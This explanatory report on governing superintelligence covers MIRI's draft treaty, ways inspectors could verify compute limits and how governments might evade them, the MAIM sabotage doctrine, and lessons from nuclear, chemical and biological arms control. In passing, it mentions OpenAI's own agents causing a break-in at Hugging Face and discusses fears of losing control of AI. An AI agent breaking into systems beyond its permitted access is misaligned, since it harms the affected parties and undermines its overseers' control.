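Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site that inspectors could visit. The government would then update a register of these chips every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving any, and keep broken chips on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the owner of a smaller one couldn't easily break the main limit. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, because Scher and colleagues themselves expect, in an appendix, that the authorities would need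 two years to find all the clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on faster AI chips or on spreading training over many sites. Scientists could not publish on or teach any topic that officials classed as prohibited. Without these rules, more efficient training methods would eventually force inspectors to monitor home computers. American and Chinese officials could enforce the rules by interviewing researchers, keeping track of where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so officials could plausibly keep track of many of them. A few people with a new idea and ordinary computers might still escape notice.

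A government that suspected a secret project could request a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But every challenge inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own soil, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. These are the two countries best able to cheat, and each would have to rely on its own spies and on whatever action it was prepared to take alone against the other.

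Under the draft, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act alone. It could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and the council would review its actions afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could also use these powers against countries that never joined. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence.

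This is the draft's weakest point legally, because a treaty can't impose duties on a country that hasn't accepted it. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one. A nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would also have made no promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues reply that one failure anywhere would endanger everyone, and that making a threat explicit reduces the chance of having to carry it out. That argument will persuade only governments that already expect superintelligence to be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

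### How each side would check

Inspectors would need to check whether each declared data centre is doing what its owner says and whether any data centres are undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to do this.

Suppose China declares a data centre with 10,000 chips and says it uses them only to answer people's questions. Inspectors would start by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with sales records. The operator would keep a record of every job, ideally one produced by the chips themselves. A small cluster of computers that both governments had vetted would repeat a random sample of the jobs and check that the results matched. Power meters would show how heavily the chips were being used overall. If the declared jobs accounted for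 only 70% of the electricity, the inspectors would want to know what had used the rest.

Devices that monitor traffic on the cables between chips would provide another check. Training produces far more traffic than answering questions, so heavy traffic could reveal a hidden training run. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also require slow cables, which would let a data centre run existing models but not train large new ones. Advances in distributed training would weaken this check, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research on such training.

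Finding an undeclared data centre requires different methods. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from its buildings, heat and power lines. They are unsure about a site with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, since both use enough electricity to disguise a data centre. Sales records would help, but they would not account for chips that have already been smuggled. Governments would also rely on informants, since a large secret site needs builders, cooling engineers and researchers, any of whom might talk.

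The table lists Baker and colleagues' six methods along with the declarations and chip counts that support them.

| Method | What it could detect | What a rival might learn | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | False claims, once inspectors compare them with other evidence | Locations, capacity and plans | Yes, but no treaty requires them |
| Chip counts | Missing or undeclared chips | Suppliers, and the size of military computing sites | Partly; smugglers have deceived auditors |
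| Records made by the chips | Jobs that differ from the declared ones | Code, data and weights, if the records leak | Basic features exist, but not versions secure enough for a treaty |
| Network monitoring | Training disguised as everyday use | Data passing between chips, possibly including weights | Not as a proven system |
| Power meters and repeated jobs | Work missing from the declaration | How busy a site is, and any code or data needed to repeat a job | Meters exist, but the full method has unsolved problems |
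| Interviews by inspectors | Inconsistent accounts of a project | Staff knowledge and unpublished research | Yes, though people can lie |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, training or research | Whatever the insider knows | Yes, but success depends on someone coming forward |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, training or research | An agency's sources, if it shares its evidence | Yes, with uncertain results |

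Governments would probably worry most about the methods that look inside the chips or the traffic between them, because those methods examine what a rival would like to steal. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the analysis confidential, so that a vetted computer could confirm, without revealing a developer's model, that the developer had obeyed the rules. Both governments would have to trust that computer and the chips it was checking. China and the United States might each suspect a hidden back door in chips made by the other. Researchers still need a reliable way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

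An operator could also get around power readings by claiming that a declared job ran inefficiently and needed more computing than it did, then running a secret job with the difference. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently the data centre could have done the work, which Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem.

Drawing on an earlier study, Scher and colleagues suggest that engineers might need two to five years to build chip monitoring that could withstand tampering by a capable government. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres, or the chips would have to be switched off. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford judged that governments could check compliance with many kinds of AI agreement, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

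All this suits a looser treaty than MIRI's. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which is roughly what a run of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP takes. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days. To enforce the lower limit, governments would have to rely much more on informers and police work, and they would be much less sure that nobody was cheating.

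### When cheating pays

The more a government could gain by cheating, the better the checks have to be. The example below uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose a government that cheats gains g if nobody catches it and loses L if somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, cheating brings an expected loss of pL and an expected gain of (1 − p)g. The government does better by complying when:

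pL > (1 − p)g, or equivalently p > g / (g + L)

Suppose g is 10, for a model that gives the country's companies a modest advantage, and L is 40, for sanctions and lost access to chips. The chance of detection must then exceed 10/50, or 20%. If leaders instead expect superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance, g might be 1,000. With the same penalty, the chance of detection must then exceed 1,000/1,040, or about 96%.

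Several imperfect methods might together have a 96% chance of detecting a secret project. If each of six methods had a 45% chance, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.55⁶, or about 97%. In practice the combined chance would be lower because the failures would be related. A government careful enough to put a data centre underground would probably also use smuggled chips and loyal staff.

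A heavier penalty would help as well. If L were also 1,000, any chance of detection above 50% would be enough. MIRI's draft raises the penalty by threatening military strikes, but the threat deters a government only if it believes somebody would attack.

Other states also have to detect a violation in time to respond. A government might openly break the agreement by expelling the inspectors and using a declared data centre for a forbidden run. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. Their draft would give a government accused of cheating five days to explain itself.

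The calculation changes if leaders believe that the winner of the race may lose control of the AI it builds. Let q be the chance of that and C the damage to the winner. A government that cheats successfully can then expect (1 − q)g − qC instead of g. If g is 1,000 and C is 10,000, the expected gain disappears when q reaches 1/11, or about 9%. Above that level, the government would be better off complying even if it were certain not to be caught. A lower estimate makes little difference. If leaders put the chance at 5%, the expected gain is still 450, and with a penalty of 40 the chance of detection must still exceed about 92% to deter cheating.

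This is why Scher and colleagues call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and the temptation to cheat an illusion. Some experts fear the outcome enough for that argument to hold. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). But whether a country cheats depends on what its leaders and generals believe, and a leader who trusts the country's own engineers may put the chance close to zero.

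A leader who feared superintelligence might still race to build it if a rival seemed likely to do so anyway. Holding back alone would not remove the danger, and getting there first might seem safer. Inspections would therefore still matter, because they could show each government that the other had stopped. They would also have to deter smaller violations, such as training a better hacking model.

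### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested how states could restrain the race to superintelligence without first agreeing on a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it, and either would be a disaster for other countries.

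A threatened government would therefore sabotage the project. It could begin with spying, move on to hacking that quietly spoiled a training run, and as a last resort attack the data centre or its power supply. If every government expected this, none would gain much by rushing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think great powers are already close to this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to be clear about what would provoke each response, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that no such rush is under way.

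In the calculation above, sabotage works by removing g. A government that expects its project to fail can be deterred even if it doesn't fear punishment.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. They argue that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a government would strike first, based on what its spies think a rival is about to achieve. The government may start a war over an ordinary research project if its spies are wrong, but it may act too late if it waits for certainty. David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, similarly argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals would need to act well before recursive self-improvement began, because progress after that point could be too fast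 and too hard to see from outside.

Sabotage might also achieve less than its supporters hope. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places, and bombing a data centre doesn't erase what researchers have learned. Supporters can reply that delay is still valuable, and that AI companies are not very good at keeping secrets, so a rival would probably know more than critics assume. But even OpenAI needed more than a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, so a foreign intelligence service could easily misread what was happening inside a laboratory.

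An accident like that could also look like a deliberate attack. If MAIM describes the real situation even roughly, rival governments need a quick way to explain such accidents to each other.

### What the United States and China have agreed

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, prints both governments' accounts. The American account calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", following President Trump's terminology, while the Chinese account calls them the "AI Dialogue". Neither mentions a limit on superintelligence.

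The White House hasn't said who will run the channel between Washington and Beijing or which incidents it will cover, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

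In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Without a federal reporting law, Washington might have nothing to tell Beijing until a company chose to report an incident. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

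MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty in stages includes a similar channel at an early stage, when the two governments would also send each other confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. The September announcement includes neither the reports nor the notices.

The two governments also start from different positions. Arab48 reported that before the summit Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI down, though he said the authorities could step in if necessary. Axios reported in September that he considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needed. VOA reports that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead.

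China's official position is more favourable to international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control and that countries shouldn't form exclusive groups or obstruct one another's AI development. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither proposal includes a cap on training, and both fit China's interest in ending American chip controls. A treaty like MIRI's would require the United States to give up its lead and China to stop improving the AI chips it hopes will free it from those controls.

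### Britain's compact and the companies' promises

In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the British institute, warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as seeing "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

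Part of the concern comes from the institute's own tests. It had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is good evidence of rapid progress in hacking, but weaker evidence about whether AI will soon be able to improve itself without people.

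Burnham wants the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles. Two cover the openness, incident reports and outside checks that Burnham wants from developers. The other two are that people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, and that AI must serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

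None of the principles limits training. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those may show how demanding the compact would be. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block anything he thought would slow American companies down. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

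Some of the people building frontier models have asked for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that recursive self-improvement without enough safeguards could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, TimesLIVE reports. Under his plan, companies would coordinate how fast they advance and let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, and governments would cooperate across borders.

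Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Slowing down together is harder because competitors that agree to hold back their products could break competition law unless a government allows it, and an American agreement would not bind Chinese companies. Outside evaluators could still help in later negotiations, because a foreign government has more reason to believe a company's claims if someone independent has checked them.

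None of these initiatives sets a legally binding limit on AI. The US–China arrangement is a political commitment, the Manchester Compact is only a plan, and companies can abandon their promises. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the countries that ratify it. But it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, sets no limit on training, and lets governments exempt work that protects their national security.

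## What do the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties show?

Governments have not yet agreed to limit AI training, but they have agreed to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than leaders once feared, partly because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and that inspectors can count. Inspectors have watched the destruction of huge chemical stockpiles, yet Syria kept gassing its own people after it joined the chemical treaty. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it. Training a frontier model takes scarce equipment, as making a nuclear weapon does. But once a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy can make more, as they could with a germ.

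### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces where the offer came from and why it failed. The offer began with a group of experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project. They thought inspections alone would be too weak, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

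Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations (UN), made it tougher. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that punishment might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its nuclear resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. Under the Soviet counter-proposal, the United States would first destroy its bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would punish its own violators. In December 1946 Baruch's plan won ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

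Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Even with goodwill on both sides, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to strike. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* calls giving up this kind of power "largely symbolic", but for Stalin it would have carried a real military risk.

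An AI treaty would face the same argument about who goes first. If China opened its data centres before American companies stopped training, the United States could learn a great deal and then abandon the deal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, one of which concludes that rivals won't accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have been easier between equals, so the prospects may be a little better today. The United States had bombs in 1946 and the Soviet Union had none, whereas the leading Chinese AI company may be only months behind its American competitors.

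### Why inspectors count uranium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is much less ambitious. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these other members keep their promise.

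Nuclear checks focus on material because knowledge had spread too far to control. After Hiroshima, many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that had to be kept from the Soviet Union. Scientists replied that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was building the industry to make a bomb. The US government published a semi-technical account of the bomb project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design in about three years.

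But even a copied design is useless without fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and weapons designers generally want about 90%. Raising that share, called enrichment, usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant that can dissolve the reactor's intensely radioactive fuel.

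Inspectors track nuclear material much as auditors track money. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 60, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure only 88, the operator has to explain the missing two. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals help show whether anyone has moved the material.

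This works less well at the largest plants. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

Computer chips are easier to count than uranium but also easier to hide. Inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium on a cloth wiped across a wall, but chips leave no comparable trace. Chips are also reusable, so a government could train a forbidden model on declared chips and still have all of them in place when inspectors came to count them.

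Nuclear inspection is modest in scale. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility. An AI agreement covering only sites able to train frontier models might need fewer visits, but one as broad as MIRI's draft treaty, which covers every cluster of more than 16 H100s, would probably need many more.

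### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Accounting can reveal that declared material is missing, but not that a country has a secret plant. Iraq was a member of the NPT in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly checked its declared uranium while it secretly built equipment to enrich more, some of it at the same nuclear complex they visited. Inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much greater powers. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

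In North Korea, the inspectors themselves caught the discrepancy. In 1992 the country said it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but chemical analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. The IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for several years, then collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade's warning from the inspectors but did not find a way to stop the weapons program.

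An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015. Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections, and other countries lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, and Iran later began to break the limits.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick if Iran enriched it further, according to Radio Farda (2025). Inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed several of the sites that month. They have not been able to check the stockpile since. In September 2026, during a second war, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according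 to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that the agency's inability to check doesn't prove that Iran has diverted anything.

Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the IAEA inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. That doesn't make the inspectors responsible for it. MIRI's draft AI treaty relies on the threat of military strikes, and Iran shows that carrying out a strike can cause inspectors to lose access. Nobody outside Iran knows where its most dangerous nuclear material has gone, and a model's weights would be even harder to trace.

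### Nine nuclear powers

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine do, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments failed to act, and many countries never wanted a bomb. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build nuclear weapons. But inspections made it easier for a country to go without them, because it could see that its neighbours were probably doing the same.

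A similar result for AI would be a great success against some kinds of misuse. If only nine governments could run a model capable of designing a new virus, criminals would find that model much harder to get. People who believe that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end human civilisation would consider the same result a failure.

### Chemical stockpiles and chemical attacks

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, no member, however powerful, may keep chemical weapons. The treaty defines these weapons by their purpose, so the ban also covers newly invented poisons. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and in a suitable quantity.

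Inspectors also need something more concrete to look for, so the treaty has three lists, known as schedules:

- **Schedule 1** covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, including the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may keep up to one tonne in total for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals with some commercial use. One example is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and weapon-makers can turn into mustard gas.
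- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now an ingredient in making plastics.

Governments must declare factories that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can then send inspectors to check that a factory is making what its owner says.

The OPCW has also verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, most of them Russian or American. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline. Inspectors could watch workers burn or neutralise the chemicals and be confident that those weapons were gone. If inspectors watched a company delete a model's weights, they would not know whether somebody had kept a copy.

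Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a surprise "challenge inspection" of another. Wasil and colleagues explain that the suspected country can't refuse, and that the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft, by contrast, gives China and the United States a veto. But even a strong power is useful only if governments are willing to use it, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

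Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by some counts. It declared 26 chemical weapons sites and handed over its declared stockpile for destruction. UN and OPCW investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again, as well as chlorine bombs. Chlorine isn't on the convention's schedules of controlled chemicals because much of the world uses it to clean drinking water, though using it as a weapon is illegal. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the OPCW's main penalty was to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021.

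Inspectors are still finding out how much President Bashar al-Assad's government hid. The OPCW believes there may have been about 100 undeclared sites, according to AP (2026). Inspectors have made far more progress since rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, because the new government has cooperated and let them into places they had never been able to enter. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. By November Syria had given them more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

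Russia's case shows that inspectors looking for tonnes of chemical weapons are unlikely to find a small, secret programme, since an assassin needs only a few drops. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied involvement.

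Novichok also wasn't on the schedules at the time. Members added several types in 2019, but not the one used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny the following year. The general ban applied anyway. A list combined with a general ban would suit AI better than either alone. Officials could inspect training runs above a compute threshold, while a broader law forbade using smaller models to cause serious harm. That law would still apply when developers found a way to get the same ability from less computing.

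### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Members may not make or keep biological weapons, but they may use any germ for medicine or other peaceful purposes. They are supposed to report each year on subjects such as their laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks, but nobody has a routine right to check the reports.

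The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it on a huge scale. According to Wasil and colleagues, its Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities and prepared some of them for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto action there.

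Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from scientists who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek went to the United States in 1992. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years. This suggests that a secret AI project might not leak quickly, although Soviet scientists risked far more by talking than most AI researchers would. A government that wants early warning of such a project should make it safe for researchers to come forward.

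Inspectors would have had a difficult job even with a right to enter. Weapon-makers and vaccine manufacturers both grow bacteria in heated tanks called fermenters, and both may use centrifuges to concentrate the product and freeze-dryers to preserve it. Iraq told UN inspectors that its factory at Al Hakam made animal feed, and did not admit until 1995 that it had produced anthrax there. Material accounting doesn't help much because germs multiply. A laboratory could keep one small vial, grow a large supply in days or weeks, and destroy that supply before inspectors arrived.

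In the 1990s negotiators drafted a protocol that would have required countries to declare important facilities and accept visits. They were still arguing about its details, including whether members could keep separate export controls, when the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said that a country could hide weapons work in a laboratory it didn't have to declare. They also feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. Closer inspections would have caught more cheating but also exposed more secrets, so it would have been hard to satisfy both objections.

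Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are trying again to strengthen it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by August they had provisionally agreed on about 90% of a text. The disagreements included how far the convention's decisions should depend on consensus. The group is due to meet again from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a full conference in 2027. The one after that will be in 2032. An AI treaty with conferences five years apart would be out of date most of the time, unless technical staff could change the rules in between.

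CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The convention probably did make them less respectable, but germs are also unpredictable and can infect the attacker's own soldiers. And without inspections, nobody can be sure how many governments have complied. The new US–China channel for AI incidents has the same weakness, because it depends on what each government chooses to report.

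### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI resembles different weapons at different stages, as the table shows.

| Technology | What is hard to obtain | Civilian demand for it | Can someone copy or grow more from a sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Small | No |
| Chemical weapon | Certain ingredients, and skill in handling them | Large for many ingredients | No |
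| Biological weapon | The right germ, and skill in growing and spreading it | Large for the equipment | Yes |
| Training a frontier model | Thousands of advanced chips | Very large | No |
| Running an open-weight model | Enough chips to run it | Very large | Yes, the weights copy perfectly |

The nuclear comparison is strongest before training, when a developer still has to obtain the chips, and much weaker once the weights are public. Hatz notes that a country with a nuclear bomb can't give everyone else one, as a developer can with a model by publishing its weights. After release, governments may do better to control the next physical step, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

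Civilian demand makes even the first stage harder. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 5% or less, so a government can restrict bomb-grade material without cutting off their fuel. But the advanced chips that train a frontier model can also run a hospital's software or forecast the weather. A limit on large connected clusters would affect far fewer users than a limit on chips.

Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements, including the three treaties described here, and concluded that any AI agreement will need strong verification. They note that the Soviet Union cheated on the biological treaty, the one weapons ban without inspections. That is good evidence that promises alone are not enough, but weaker evidence that inspections would have worked. Biological weapons work is hard to distinguish from ordinary medicine, which made cheating easy and may be partly why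 the treaty has no inspections. Inspectors were also rarely the first to expose a secret programme. An opposition group exposed Iran's, and defectors revealed the Soviet Union's. Inspectors were most useful for checking what governments had declared and following up on what others had found.

Hatz reviews the arguments of critics of the nuclear analogy, who object that AI is a general technology used throughout the economy, while a bomb has one main purpose. They add that private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, and progress is too fast for slow institutions. They also say that experts disagree about the danger of AI, whereas everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies not to copy. She also cites Mauricio Baker, lead author of the RAND paper on AI verification,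 who argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and prepare in advance.

Zaidi and Dafoe identify a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that may be harder to overcome. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, more bombs give it little extra security. That made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to accept limits. Nobody knows of a similar point for AI, so a government might always expect to gain something from a better model. Fear of losing control of AI could outweigh that gain, but no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has yet convinced leaders of the danger.

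## What do the limits on cloning, gene editing and encryption show?

Some technologies depend mainly on knowledge, which is much harder to control than a material like uranium. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974 and resumed them under rules that most laboratories followed. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person, and only one scientist's team has produced gene-edited babies. The US government tried for years to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, then gave up. The limits that held either let most of the work continue or forbade something few people wanted to buy. Frontier AI has hundreds of millions of users, so a ban on building better models would be harder to maintain.

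### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape.

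In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, a study of bans in genetics, one kind would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. No law backed the request, but scientists appear to have followed it.

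The pause lasted seven months. It ended with a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports the organisers' conclusion that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments required only ordinary laboratory rules, such as not eating at the bench. The riskiest permitted ones required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust, along with weakened bacteria that could not grow outside the laboratory. Scientists would put off a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

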